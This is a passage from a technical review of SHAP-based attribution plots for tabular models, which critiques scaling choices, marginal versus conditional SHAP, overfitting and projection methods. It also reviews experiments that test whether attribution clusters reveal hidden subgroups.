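cheem divides each column by its range, which has effects that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't. A column's variance after range scaling depends on the shape of its distribution:

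| Attribution column | Variance after range scaling |
|---|---|
| Two equal clumps | 0.25 |
| Evenly spread values | 0.083 |
| Bell-shaped, 1,000 rows | about 0.024 |
| Bell-shaped, with one value 50 standard deviations out | about 0.001 |

A column with two clumps thus has ten times the variance of a bell-shaped one, and the first component will give that column more weight. Since tree models produce clumped attributions wherever they have an influential threshold, cheem's scaling tends to produce pictures with visible clusters. The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where a single extreme attribution nearly removes a predictor from the picture.

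The rescaled attribution panel is the right one to compare with the data panel. But attributions already share a unit, so an analyst looking for groups that matter to the predictions should also draw the panel without rescaling.

### How absent predictors vary

The difference between marginal and conditional SHAP is largest when one predictor is a copy of another. Let $x_2$ equal $x_1$ in every row, with mean zero, and compare three models at an observation where both predictors are 1. All three predict 1 there and agree on every other row.

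| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| $2x_1-x_2$ | (2, −1) | (½, ½) |

The marginal values are the coefficients. Each predictor determines the other, so in the conditional calculation the first one added moves the average prediction from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets half. Conditional SHAP therefore assigns half the prediction to $x_2$ even when the model is $x_1$ alone.

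Marginal SHAP distinguishes the models, but only by evaluating them at combinations of feature values that never occur. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from −3 to 3, the model $2x_1-x_2$ never predicts more than 3 on real rows, but the marginal calculation includes cases such as $x_1=3$, $x_2=-3$, where it predicts 9. The large attributions of opposite sign in the last row of the table describe behaviour that the model does not show on any real row.

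Copies are an extreme case, but ordinary correlation has a milder version of the same effect. Take the model $f(x)=x_1$ again, now with normally distributed predictors of variance one and a correlation of 0.6. Knowing only $x_2$, the best guess for the prediction is $0.6x_2$. The conditional SHAP values come out as

$$\phi_1=x_1-0.3x_2,\qquad \phi_2=0.3x_2.$$

Standardising the columns removes the factor of 0.3 from $\phi_2$, so the unused predictor has as much spread as the other predictor in the attribution panel. The correlation between the two columns is 0.6 in the data and 0.35 in the attributions, so the first standardised component explains 80 per cent of the variance in the data panel and 68 per cent in the attribution panel. The panels differ even though the model is linear, so comparing them is a valid test for non-linearity only with marginal SHAP.

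Marginal SHAP suits an analyst who wants to know which inputs the fitted model uses, for instance because one of them is a protected characteristic. Conditional SHAP is better for finding which measurements carry information about the prediction, whether or not the model uses them. The names vary, so it helps to check the documentation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*).

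When some predictors are near-copies of each other, two training runs with different random seeds may also produce models that predict equally well but rely on different copies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that under these conditions no ranking of predictors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for the model $x_1$ and $x_2$ first for the model $x_2$, so it changes if refitting replaces one model with the other. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. Leaving the two predictors unranked avoids both problems, but the ranking is then incomplete.

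The remedy in *The Attribution Impossibility* is to average attributions over many refitted models, which gives a variance inversely proportional to the number of models. For the models $x_1$ and $x_2$, the average would be (½, ½). But this average describes the training procedure, so it can't explain one particular fitted model. For the paired plot, an easy precaution is to refit the model with a few different seeds and check whether the loadings of the attribution components change.

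### Probabilities or log-odds

Many classifiers compute a score on the *log-odds* scale and then convert it to a probability. If a class has probability p, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), so a score of 0 means a probability of one half. Attributions can explain either the score or the probability.

A score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.982, and a score of 8 to 0.9997. On the log-odds scale, the steps from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 8 are the same size. In probability, the first step is 0.482 and the second is 0.018, so the first is about 27 times as large.

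To see how this changes the panel, suppose a patient's score starts at 0, and each of two risk factors adds 4. The factors are independent, and half of the patients have each one. The marginal SHAP values are as follows.

| Risk factors | Log-odds | Probability | Attributions, log-odds | Attributions, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | (−2, −2) | (−0.183, −0.183) |
| First only | 4 | 0.982 | (2, −2) | (0.183, −0.067) |
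| Second only | 4 | 0.982 | (−2, 2) | (−0.067, 0.183) |
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 | (2, 2) | (0.067, 0.067) |

In log-odds the four groups form a square, just as they do in the data, because the model is additive on this scale. In probability the square is distorted. The patients with no risk factor are 0.38 away from those with one, who are 0.18 away from those with both. The two factors also interact on this scale. A patient with both factors gets an attribution of 0.067 for the first, while a patient with only that factor gets 0.183, because either factor alone brings the probability close to its maximum.

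The log-odds and probability scales are both valid, but they make different observations stand out. Lin and Fukuyama explain log-odds when there are two classes. In one of their examples, a person's predicted log-odds of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year are −6.75, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. A contribution that took this person from −4.75 to −6.75 would look large in a log-odds panel, with a length of 2, but would lower the probability by less than one percentage point. On the log-odds scale, an analyst interested in decisions that change near a threshold of one half may therefore be looking at clusters of people whose predictions are far from that threshold. The probability scale places these people close together, but it also places risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 close together, and that difference could matter a great deal in screening for a rare disease.

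For classifiers with more than two classes, Lin and Fukuyama put the attribution vectors for the classes side by side instead of using the whole-number coding of the penguin example. Four measurements and three classes would give 12 columns. If the explained outputs are probabilities, some of these columns are redundant. The three probabilities sum to one, so a predictor's three attributions sum to zero, and any two determine the third.

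### Training rows and held-out rows

If a row was in the training data, its outcome influenced the fitted model and therefore the row's own attributions. A flexible model may even have memorised the outcome.

Random forests allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips with no relation to the predictors, and the trees keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class. Each tree trains on $n$ rows drawn with replacement, and this sample contains any given row with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, about 63 per cent. A tree that trained on the row returns the row's own label. A tree that didn't returns the label of some neighbouring row, which matches half the time. On average, then, a share of about

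$$0.63+0.37\times0.5\approx0.82$$

of the trees vote for a label that is pure noise. By the sum rule, the attributions of rows labelled 1 add up to about +0.32 and those of rows labelled 0 to about −0.32. An analyst who colours the attribution panel by observed class could see two well-separated groups that do not exist. For new rows, the forest's predictions would be unrelated to the labels and the colours would mix.

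Spyrison and colleagues compute attributions for the training data, and their classification forests allow leaves with a single observation in data sets of up to 500 rows. The worked code in cheem's introductory vignette also computes attributions for the same rows used to train each model. Penguin species differ in their measurements, so the separation in their examples isn't necessarily spurious, but the plot alone can't show how much of it would remain with new penguins.

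One of the vignette's examples fits a forest to the alcohol content of wines and calls R's predict function without supplying any rows. For this kind of forest, the call returns *out-of-bag* predictions, each of which averages only the trees that didn't train on the row being predicted. A wine's attributions add up to the whole forest's prediction, but the panel of observed and predicted values shows the out-of-bag prediction, which is usually less accurate. In the vignette's other examples with tree models, the models predict the rows they were trained on, which makes them look better than they are.

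The remedy is to fit the model on one part of the data and plot the rest. With fewer than a hundred rows, that may leave too few points. The analyst can then split the rows into, say, ten parts and explain each part with a model trained on the other nine. The points then come from ten slightly different models, and differences between the models can look like groups of observations. Colouring the points by part will show whether this has happened.

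A shuffled-label control is also worth running. The analyst randomly reorders the outcomes, refits the model with the same settings and redraws the attribution panel. Any remaining structure can't come from a relation between the predictors and the outcome. Some will remain even for held-out rows, because a forest trained on noise still has thresholds and the data still have clusters. A single shuffle may be unusual, so it is better to choose a measure of separation in advance and compute it for 19 shuffles. If the predictors and the outcome were unrelated, the real model would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them.

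### What two components leave out

A rule that applies to few observations may contribute too little variance to appear in the first two components, even if its effect on those observations is large. If the rule adds $h$ to the predictions for a share $q$ of observations, the variance of its contribution is $h^2q(1-q)$.

Suppose an additive model has three independent predictors, and the attributions of the first two have variances of 4 and 2.25. The model uses the third only to add 10 to the prediction for 1 per cent of observations, so its attributions have a variance of $100\times0.01\times0.99=0.99$. The first two principal components therefore correspond to the first two predictors and hold 86 per cent of the variance. A plot of these components does not separate the 1 per cent from the other observations, although the third predictor raises their predictions by five times the standard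 deviation of the first predictor's attributions. It would have to add more than 15 for its effect to appear in the first two components.

A high percentage above the panel thus doesn't guarantee that the panel shows every group. Range scaling doesn't help either, because it gives the rare rule's column a variance of 0.01, less than half that of a bell-shaped column with 1,000 rows.

Low percentages of explained variance need a baseline for comparison. With nine standardised predictors whose attributions are uncorrelated, the first two components together explain about 22 per cent of the variance. If they explain 30 per cent in a paired plot of nine predictors, the plot shows only slightly more structure than this, and much of what it shows may be due to chance.

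cheem fixes the number of components at two, so the analyst has to compute any others separately. Plotting the third component against the fourth is a start. It is also useful to calculate how far each observation lies from the plane of the plot, measured in the full attribution space. In the example with the rare rule, this distance is 9.9 for the affected observations and 0.1 for everyone else, so sorting the table by it finds them immediately.

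### UMAP and t-SNE

Some analysts replace PCA with UMAP, or with t-SNE, an older neighbour-preserving method. Both can show groups that PCA would need many components to show. UMAP links each observation to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours and measures these links relative to the local spacing, so it treats sparse and dense regions alike. But this can also turn chance clumps in a continuous cloud into separate clusters. The sizes of the clusters and the distances between them don't mean much, and there are no loadings to show which predictors account for a cluster.

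PCA projects points onto perpendicular directions, which can shorten the distance between two points but can't lengthen it. If two groups are 5 units apart in the scores, every pair with one member in each group is at least 5 units apart in the full table of attributions. This applies to the scores in their original units, before cheem stretches the axes. Groups that overlap in a PCA plot may still be separate in the full table. UMAP can produce false gaps as well as false overlaps.

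Lin and Fukuyama prefer PCA for showing how clusters are related, because UMAP tends to misplace them relative to each other. Their demonstration uses eight clusters in the attributions of the boosted trees from their Alzheimer's study. Within each cluster, they average each predictor's attributions for each of the three diagnoses and treat the three averages as a step in three dimensions. They join each cluster's steps end to end into a path and use PCA to draw all eight paths in one plane. The paths form three groups, which match the three diagnoses.

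This supports PCA less than it seems to. By the sum rule, each path must end at the cluster's average prediction, measured from the overall average. If the model is accurate and each cluster mostly contains patients with one diagnosis, the endpoints will fall into three groups whatever the attributions are. The better reason to trust PCA here is that a linear projection can't create a gap.

UMAP can still be useful for suggesting groups, as long as the analyst checks them. The members of a real cluster should be closer to each other than to outsiders in the full attribution table, and the cluster should still appear when UMAP is rerun with a different random seed or number of neighbours.

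### What attributions can reveal about a model

Better choices of scale and projection don't remove the limits of the attributions themselves. People often want attributions to show how a prediction would change if one predictor changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied this question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024).

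Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. *Completeness* is the sum rule. *Linearity* means that in an additive model a predictor's attribution depends only on that predictor's own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path from a reference point to the observation.

Now suppose a user looks at the attribution of one predictor and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the observation, for example that the prediction rises with the predictor or that it falls. The user's *sensitivity* is the guaranteed probability of detecting a fall when there is one, and the *specificity* is the guaranteed probability of not reporting a fall when there is none. Both guarantees have to hold for every model in the class under consideration. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

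$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity},$$

and somebody who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves equality.

The idea behind the proof fits into one dimension. Let a predictor be evenly spread between −1 and 1, and consider an observation at 0.1 and its neighbourhood from −0.1 to 0.3, which contains 20 per cent of the data. One model is $f(x)=x$ in this neighbourhood and another is $f(x)=0.2-x$, so one rises and the other falls. Both predict 0.1 at the observation, and both average 0.1 over the neighbourhood. Let both models average $m$ over the remaining 80 per cent. With a single predictor, the attribution is just the prediction minus the average prediction, which for both models is

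$$0.1-(0.2\times0.1+0.8m)=0.08-0.8m.$$

We can give both models any attribution we like by choosing $m$. The attribution is 0 when $m=0.1$ and 1 when $m=-1.15$. It depends on the model's behaviour far from the observation, so we can't use it to tell whether the model rises or falls nearby.

This requires some of the background data to lie outside the neighbourhood and the model class to be rich enough to contain functions with such bends. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal the slope. The theorem also concerns the worst case within the class, so attributions might be more reliable for ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with calculations for simple models and experiments.

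The simple models are the functions $ax^n-x$ with a fixed power $n$ and a normally distributed coefficient $a$. At $x=1$, under a mild condition on the background data, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases.

The experiments used five tabular and three image data sets, with ten neural networks trained on each. For 20 test observations per data set, they varied one predictor at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the network's output. They then tested whether the attributions could predict if raising the predictor would increase the output more than lowering it would, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that predictor. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Ordinary gradients and two other methods based on the model's local behaviour sometimes did much better on the tabular data,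 but no method did on the images.

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises it too broadly, as an impossibility for attribution methods in general, even though Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

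Günther and colleagues use a different criterion in later theoretical work. Suppose we know a model's function class and its prediction for one observation. An explanation is *informative* if it narrows the candidate functions to a set that is less able to fit random labels. By this criterion, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow trees. Günther and colleagues conjecture that only simple functions have useful local explanations at every point.

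Both results concern an explanation of a single observation, whereas a paired plot uses hundreds or thousands of explanations of the same model. In the one-dimensional example, two attributions are enough to distinguish the rising model from the falling one, which a single attribution could not do. The attribution at 0.2 minus the attribution at 0.1 is $f(0.2)-f(0.1)$, because the average prediction cancels, and this difference is +0.1 for the rising model and −0.1 for the falling one. Günther and colleagues similarly suggest reporting explanations for a whole region around an observation. In an additive model with many predictors, plotting a predictor's attributions against its values recovers the shape of its curve, which a list of predictions would not show directly.

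The advantage shrinks when the model has interactions. The attribution of one predictor then also depends on the others, and a table with dozens of columns may have no two observations that differ in only one of them. PCA discards more information, since a point's position in the attribution panel no longer shows its individual attributions or the predictor values that went with them. The paired plot can still be useful for finding groups, but the impossibility theorem rules out using a single point's attributions to predict what would happen if its measurements changed. In one example that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise, researchers designing cancer trials took eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero to have no effect on patients' survival.

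The direct way to answer such a question is to change the predictor and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if there is a known limit on how steep the model can be. If the steepness is at most 1, the input changes by up to 0.05 and the output change to be detected is 0.01, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting sensitivity to a single predictor after five runs, with no false alarms. For ten predictors that may change together, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90 per cent. That would take a lot of computation for a whole table, but it is manageable for the two or three observations that an analyst has picked from the plot.

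## Experiments in which the hidden groups are known

An analyst who finds clusters in attribution space usually cannot look up whether they correspond to real groups. Several researchers have therefore used data whose groups they knew in advance but withheld from the model. They train the model on a coarser label, then check whether clusters in its attributions match the finer groups.

### Merging classes and looking for them again

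Schulz, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment on four data sets in *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space*, the journal version of their 2019 preprint, which has the same table of results. They merged the several labelled classes in each data set into two. In three of the four, they combined the first three classes into one and all the others into the second. They did this to imitate medicine, where doctors may know who is ill but not which subtype of the illness each patient has.

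Schulz and colleagues trained a random forest to tell the two merged classes apart and used SHAP values to explain its predictions. They then grouped the observations twice, once by predictor values and once by attribution vectors. Both times they used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every observation on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. They scored the results with *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), which measures agreement between the clusters found and the true classes, from about 0 for a random grouping to 1 for a perfect match.

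| Data set | Predictors | Original classes | AMI, data | AMI, attributions | AMI, two components of data | AMI, two components of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 50 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 784 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Brain scans, by age | 164 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Tumours, by immune subtype | 60,498 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

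The last two columns matter most for the paired plot, because they are computed only from what the two panels show. Reducing the attributions to two principal components lowered the score by at most 0.05. In the tumour data, two coordinates did almost as well as all 60,498 coordinates.

Schulz and colleagues also conclude that dimension reduction helps more in attribution space than in data space. On average, t-SNE raised the AMI by 0.13 for attributions and 0.06 for data. But this difference comes from the synthetic points, where t-SNE raised the attribution score from 0.59 to 0.97 and lowered the data score from 0.08 to 0.00. In the other three data sets, the average gain was 0.04 for attributions and 0.11 for data, so t-SNE helped more in data space.

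The article leaves open whether the AMI covers all observations or only one merged class, and whether the forest was trained on the rows it explained. If the scores cover all observations, they partly reflect the merged labels, which the forest was trained on. A clustering that separated the two merged classes perfectly, but split each at random into as many equal clusters as it had original classes, would score about 0.17 on the synthetic points and 0.27 on Fashion-MNIST. The actual scores were much higher, at 0.59 and 0.61, so the attributions contain information about classes that were not in the training labels. Memorised labels can't explain this, since all members of a merged class have the same label.

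The success is probably due to the forest ignoring most of the noise. The synthetic classes sit at the corners of a four-dimensional cube, but the table has 50 predictors. Suppose that 46 predictors are pure noise, that every predictor has variance one within a class, and that neighbouring classes differ by 2 on a single predictor. The squared distance between two observations then averages 100 if they belong to the same class and 104 if they belong to neighbouring classes. Individual pairs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 20, which is much larger than the difference of 4. With only the four useful predictors, the averages are 8 and 12 and the standard deviation is about 6. Using attributions has a similar effect to removing the noise predictors, because a predictor that barely affects the predictions has attributions close to zero.

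### Why brain age is the weak case

The brain scans came from 10,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The predictors were tissue densities in different brain regions, and the classes were four age groups of equal size. Here Schulz and colleagues merged the first group with the fourth, so the forest had to distinguish the youngest and oldest participants from those in the middle.

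They don't discuss why the AMI reached only 0.15. One reason may be that age is continuous, so the borders between the groups are arbitrary and people on either side of a border have similar brains. But the youngest and oldest groups don't share a border, and they should be the easiest pair to tell apart.

The choice of label may explain more. Suppose the density of some region declines steadily with age. A forest trained to recognise "youngest or oldest" then learns a U-shaped effect, with high predictions at both extremes. The two hidden groups therefore fall at the same point on that region's attribution axis, as very low and very high blood pressure did in an earlier example.

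Some separation could remain if other regions change only late in life, because the forest could use those regions to identify the oldest participants but not the youngest. This explanation fits the low score, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### The missing baseline

The comparison in these experiments isn't quite fair, because the attributions come from a forest trained on labels, while the clustering of the raw data used none. In the tumour data, the labels help the forest find which of 60,498 gene measurements are relevant. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the large gain in AMI, if any, comes from the SHAP values rather than the labels.

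A better test would include other representations that use the same labels. The simplest would keep only the predictors with the highest importance in the forest, or multiply each column by its importance. In the calculation with 50 predictors, keeping the right four is enough to reveal the groups without any attributions. Another option is *forest proximity*, an older measure that defines the similarity of two observations as the share of trees in which they end in the same leaf. Schulz and colleagues applied PCA, t-SNE and a third reduction method to the raw data, but none of these uses the labels.

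*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) reports an earlier comparison that did include a second supervised representation. The comparison used a model built with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and measured how well different clusterings explained the variance of the outcome, the CERAD score from Alzheimer's research. Clustering the raw data did no better than random. Clustering by XGBoost's "path" attributions, which follow each observation's route through the trees, did significantly better, and clustering by SHAP values did significantly better still. This suggests the choice of attribution method matters. But the outcome was not a hidden group, and attributions that add up to an accurate prediction are bound to explain some of its variance.

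*Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) comes closest to the missing baseline, though its purpose is to correct predicted probabilities, so that about 20 per cent of patients given a 20 per cent risk have the disease. The usual corrections apply one formula to everybody. This method divides the observations into four clusters, fits a correction for each, and mixes the corrections according to how close an observation is to each cluster's centre. A penalty keeps the four corrections close to the common one.

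They formed the clusters from three representations in turn: the original predictors, the SHAP values of an XGBoost model, and a list of the leaves in which each observation ended. The leaf lists are close relatives of forest proximities, because two observations with many leaves in common have a high proximity. (Lavi and colleagues gave rare leaves more weight and compressed the lists before clustering.)

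The measure was log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The figures below are averages over six tabular data sets, six model sizes and five random splits, computed on held-out rows. The three columns correspond to different correction formulas. Platt scaling adjusts a slope and an intercept on the log-odds scale, beta calibration has three parameters, and temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant.

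| Clusters formed from | Platt scaling | Beta calibration | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 0.2983 | 0.2990 | 0.3410 |
| Leaves | 0.2983 | 0.2986 | 0.3425 |
| Original predictors | 0.2988 | 0.2989 | 0.3441 |
| No clusters | 0.2998 | 0.2997 | 0.3456 |

SHAP values and leaves tie with Platt scaling, SHAP values lead with temperature scaling, and leaves lead with beta calibration, where SHAP values do slightly worse than the original predictors. This last result contradicts Lavi and colleagues' claim that learned representations consistently beat the original data. The differences are also tiny. With Platt scaling, clusters from the original predictors achieve two thirds of the improvement that SHAP clusters do.

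These data sets have no planted groups, and a representation could find real subtypes that don't need different corrections. So the result doesn't show that leaves would have matched SHAP values in the experiments of Schulz and colleagues. But in the one comparison of the two, SHAP values have no clear advantage over leaves, which any tree model provides directly.

### Two routes to the same class

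The synthetic classes of Schulz and colleagues form real clusters in the data, even if noise hides them. Lin and Fukuyama planted groups of a different kind. They drew 1,500 points evenly from a box in ten dimensions, with every predictor between −5 and 5. The data have no clusters, and the groups exist only in the rule that assigns the classes. It uses two scores:

$$f_1=4x_1x_2+4x_1+4x_2+\dots,\qquad f_2=4x_1x_2-4x_1-4x_2+\dots$$

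The dots stand for the other eight predictors, each multiplied by a random coefficient that is usually much smaller than 4. A third score is fixed at zero, and the probability of each class is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. Class 1 therefore mostly contains points with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both positive, and class 2 mostly contains points with both negative. Points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs mostly belong to class 3, so this class includes two groups of points, one with $x_1$ positive and one with $x_2$ positive.

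If we leave aside the eight minor predictors, the main effects in $f_1$ at (3, −3) are 12 and −12. The interaction is 4 × 3 × (−3) = −36, and each predictor gets half of it. The attributions are therefore 12 − 18 = −6 and −12 − 18 = −30. At (−3, 3), they are −30 and −6.

| Point | $f_1$ | Attributions for $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Attributions for $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | −36 | (−6, −30) | −36 | (−30, −6) |
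| (−3, 3) | −36 | (−30, −6) | −36 | (−6, −30) |

Both points almost certainly belong to class 3, and their two scores match. Yet their attribution vectors are 34 units apart for either score alone and 48 units apart for both together. As before, this distance comes entirely from the main effects.

Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on 70 per cent of the points, and the models classified 89, 94 and 96 per cent of the rest correctly. A UMAP plot of the raw data showed no meaningful clusters, but UMAP plots of the SHAP values showed four large clusters for every model, one each for classes 1 and 2 and two for class 3. A clustering algorithm confirmed that the two class 3 clusters differed in which of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was positive.

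The decision tree's picture also had many clusters of a few points each. When Lin and Fukuyama coloured the points by leaf, each of these clusters matched one of the tree's leaves. These clusters are artefacts of the tree's thresholds, since the rule has no such groups and the other two models didn't produce them.

The hand calculation shows that the two routes lie in different places, but not that there is a gap between them. The true scores change smoothly, so their attributions form a continuous surface and can't be the source of the gaps in the pictures. The fitted models learn from class labels, which change abruptly at the borders, and a model that reproduces this abrupt change leaves few points in between. UMAP may have widened the gaps further. Lin and Fukuyama judged the pictures by eye and didn't report an AMI, so it is hard to say how cleanly the groups separate in the full attribution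 table.

They also didn't draw the simple PCA panel that a paired plot would use, but we can calculate what it would show for the true scores. If we put the attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ side by side and again ignore the minor predictors, the first component follows the product $x_1x_2$ and holds 68 per cent of the variance. It separates class 3 from the other two. The remaining variance is split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so chance variation in the sample determines the direction of the second component. If it follows $x_1$, all four groups appear in different corners. If it follows $x_1+x_2$, the two routes to class 3 overlap, and if it follows $x_1-x_2$, classes 1 and 2 overlap. The panel would show 84 per cent of the variance in each case, and the third component would separate any groups that overlap in it.

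The earlier paper *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) used the same simulation with XGBoost only. It computed each point's SHAP values from models that had not trained on that point, and averaged the values over repeated random splits of the data. The same four clusters appeared, so they are unlikely to be a product of overfitting.

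With a finer setting of the clustering algorithm, the points with positive $x_1$ and $x_2$ split into two clusters, which differed in one of the minor predictors. Lin and Fukuyama take this as a sign that the method is stable, because it picked up a weak effect without losing the strong ones. The minor predictor has a nonzero coefficient in the scores, so the model was right to use it. But its effect is linear and the data are evenly spread, so the fifth cluster doesn't correspond to a distinct group of points. An analyst who didn't know the rule couldn't tell this split from the one in class 3.

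### When the known groups are the training labels

Other experiments use groups that the model was trained to predict. This is an easier test, because SHAP values add up to the model's prediction, up to a constant. Even so, attribution space doesn't always do better than the raw data.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, Lin and Fukuyama also trained a decision tree and an XGBoost model alongside the neural network. The raw pixels already separated several digits, but mixed up 3, 5 and 8, as well as 4, 7 and 9. The attributions of the XGBoost model, which classified 96 per cent of the images correctly, separated 8 from 3 and 5, and 7 from 4 and 9. The attributions of the decision tree, which classified 80 per cent correctly, again formed clusters that corresponded to its leaves. The neural network was the most accurate of the three, but its attributions merged six of the ten digits,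 so judging the models by their clusters would have ranked it too low.

In the raw Alzheimer's data, Lin and Fukuyama found two subgroups of cognitively normal people who differed in how many copies they had of APOE e4, a gene variant linked to the disease. In the SHAP values of the XGBoost model, the two subgroups formed a single cluster. They conclude that the gene contributes similarly to the predictions for both. That is a legitimate finding about the model, but someone using only the SHAP values to look for biologically distinct groups would have missed a split that is plain in the raw data.

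There are no known groups within the diagnoses to compare the clusters with, and the two papers disagree there. Both apply XGBoost to the same people and the same 39 predictors, with the same accuracy. The 2025 paper reports three clusters of Alzheimer's patients out of seven, and the 2026 paper reports two out of eight. They use different methods to compute the SHAP values, which may explain the difference, but subtypes of a disease shouldn't depend on the method.

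In both papers the Alzheimer's clusters differ mainly in which of two cognitive assessments contributes more to the prediction. In the 2025 paper, for example, the two assessments have average attributions towards Alzheimer's of 1.91 and 0.22 in one cluster, and 0.57 and 1.21 in another. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two groups may need different treatment. This goes too far, since the clusters show which test result the model relied on, and a difference in test results need not reflect a difference in the disease.

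Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, report the AMI between clusters and known diagnoses. A neural network learned from brain scans to distinguish healthy people from patients with two forms of dementia. For each scan, Singh and colleagues used an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the network's output back to the image, then averaged the result within brain regions. Two clusters formed from these regional attributions had an AMI of 0.39 with the diagnoses. The AMI was 0.32 for clusters formed from the volume and thickness of the regions, and 0.43 for clusters formed from both kinds of measurement together.

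The attributions did somewhat better than the anatomical measurements, and combining the two helped. But the study had also used the diagnoses to train the network and to choose which regional features to keep. Clustering the network's predicted probabilities alone would be a useful extra baseline, because it might match the diagnoses just as well.

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) compares the two spaces using *decision boundary maps*, images that show which class a model would predict at each position. t-SNE first projects the observations to two dimensions, using either the pixels or the attributions. A second neural network then learns to turn any position in the plane back into an image. The classifier labels each reconstructed image, and that label sets the colour of the corresponding position. *Map accuracy* is the share of observations that land on the colour of their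 predicted class.

| Images | Classifier accuracy (%) | Map accuracy, data (%) | Map accuracy, attributions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 95.3 | 25.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-4 (aeroplanes, cats, deer, ships) | 89.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |

The gain on house numbers is very large. Photographs of the same digit vary widely in colour and brightness, so pixel distances are a poor guide to which digit is shown. On the other two data sets, the map from attributions is five percentage points worse, although Watkin and colleagues summarise their results as similar or higher quality. Map accuracy depends on both the reconstruction step and the grouping. For CIFAR-4, the attributions separated the classes better in the scatterplot, but the images reconstructed from either space didn't resemble the originals. The losses may therefore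 come from the reconstruction, though the only evidence that the grouping is better is how the scatterplot looks.

The house-number map also showed groups that nobody had planted but that can be checked by looking at the images. The digits 3 and 7 each had several separate regions, and Watkin and colleagues found bright digits on dark backgrounds in some and dark digits on bright backgrounds in others. This is good evidence that attribution space can reveal different versions of one class.

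Their follow-up experiment is less convincing. They applied an edge filter, which removes brightness, only to images of 3 and 7, and retraining raised accuracy by 1.3 per cent. But choosing which images to filter requires knowing the digit, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. If the test images went through the same filter, an edges-only image would reveal that the digit was a 3 or a 7.

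### False alarms and the choice of label

Experiments with planted groups mostly measure how often a method finds groups that exist. An analyst with an unexplained cluster needs to know how often clusters appear when there are no groups, which none of these experiments was designed to measure. A suitable control would train a model on classes known to be uniform, cluster the attributions within each class, and count how often the algorithm finds more than one cluster.

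Classes 1 and 2 in the simulation of Lin and Fukuyama come close to such a control, because each has only one route. The neural network kept each class whole, the decision tree produced many small false clusters, and XGBoost produced a fifth cluster at the finer setting. The AMI scores of Schulz and colleagues don't provide such a control, because every merged class in their experiments had subgroups to find. Their article also doesn't say how many clusters the algorithm had to form. If it was the true number, the test was easier than real use, where the number is unknown.

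Even for groups that exist, success in one experiment doesn't guarantee success with a different label. Suppose we merge classes 1 and 2 of the simulation, so that the model only has to tell class 3 from the rest. Without the minor predictors, the log-odds against class 3 are

$$4x_1x_2+\log\bigl(e^{4(x_1+x_2)}+e^{-4(x_1+x_2)}\bigr).$$

Reversing the signs of both $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves this expression unchanged, and because the data are symmetric around zero, it also leaves the averages in the SHAP formula unchanged. The points (3, −3) and (−3, 3) therefore have identical attribution vectors, whereas in the three-class version their vectors were 48 units apart. The points and the two routes are the same as before, but the routes cannot be found in the attribution space of a perfect model of the coarser label.

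Whether hidden groups show up thus depends on what else the model has to distinguish. Analysts who know at least one division within a class can test this on their own data by fitting the model to only the coarser label and computing the AMI between the clusters and the withheld groups, with forest proximities as a second representation. If the score is low, the absence of clusters elsewhere in the same plot would be weak evidence that there are no other groups. A high score would show that this model and label can reveal a division of that strength, but any new cluster would still need evidence from outside the attributions, such as a measurement that the model never used.

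## Case studies of tabular models, and a test of the radial tour

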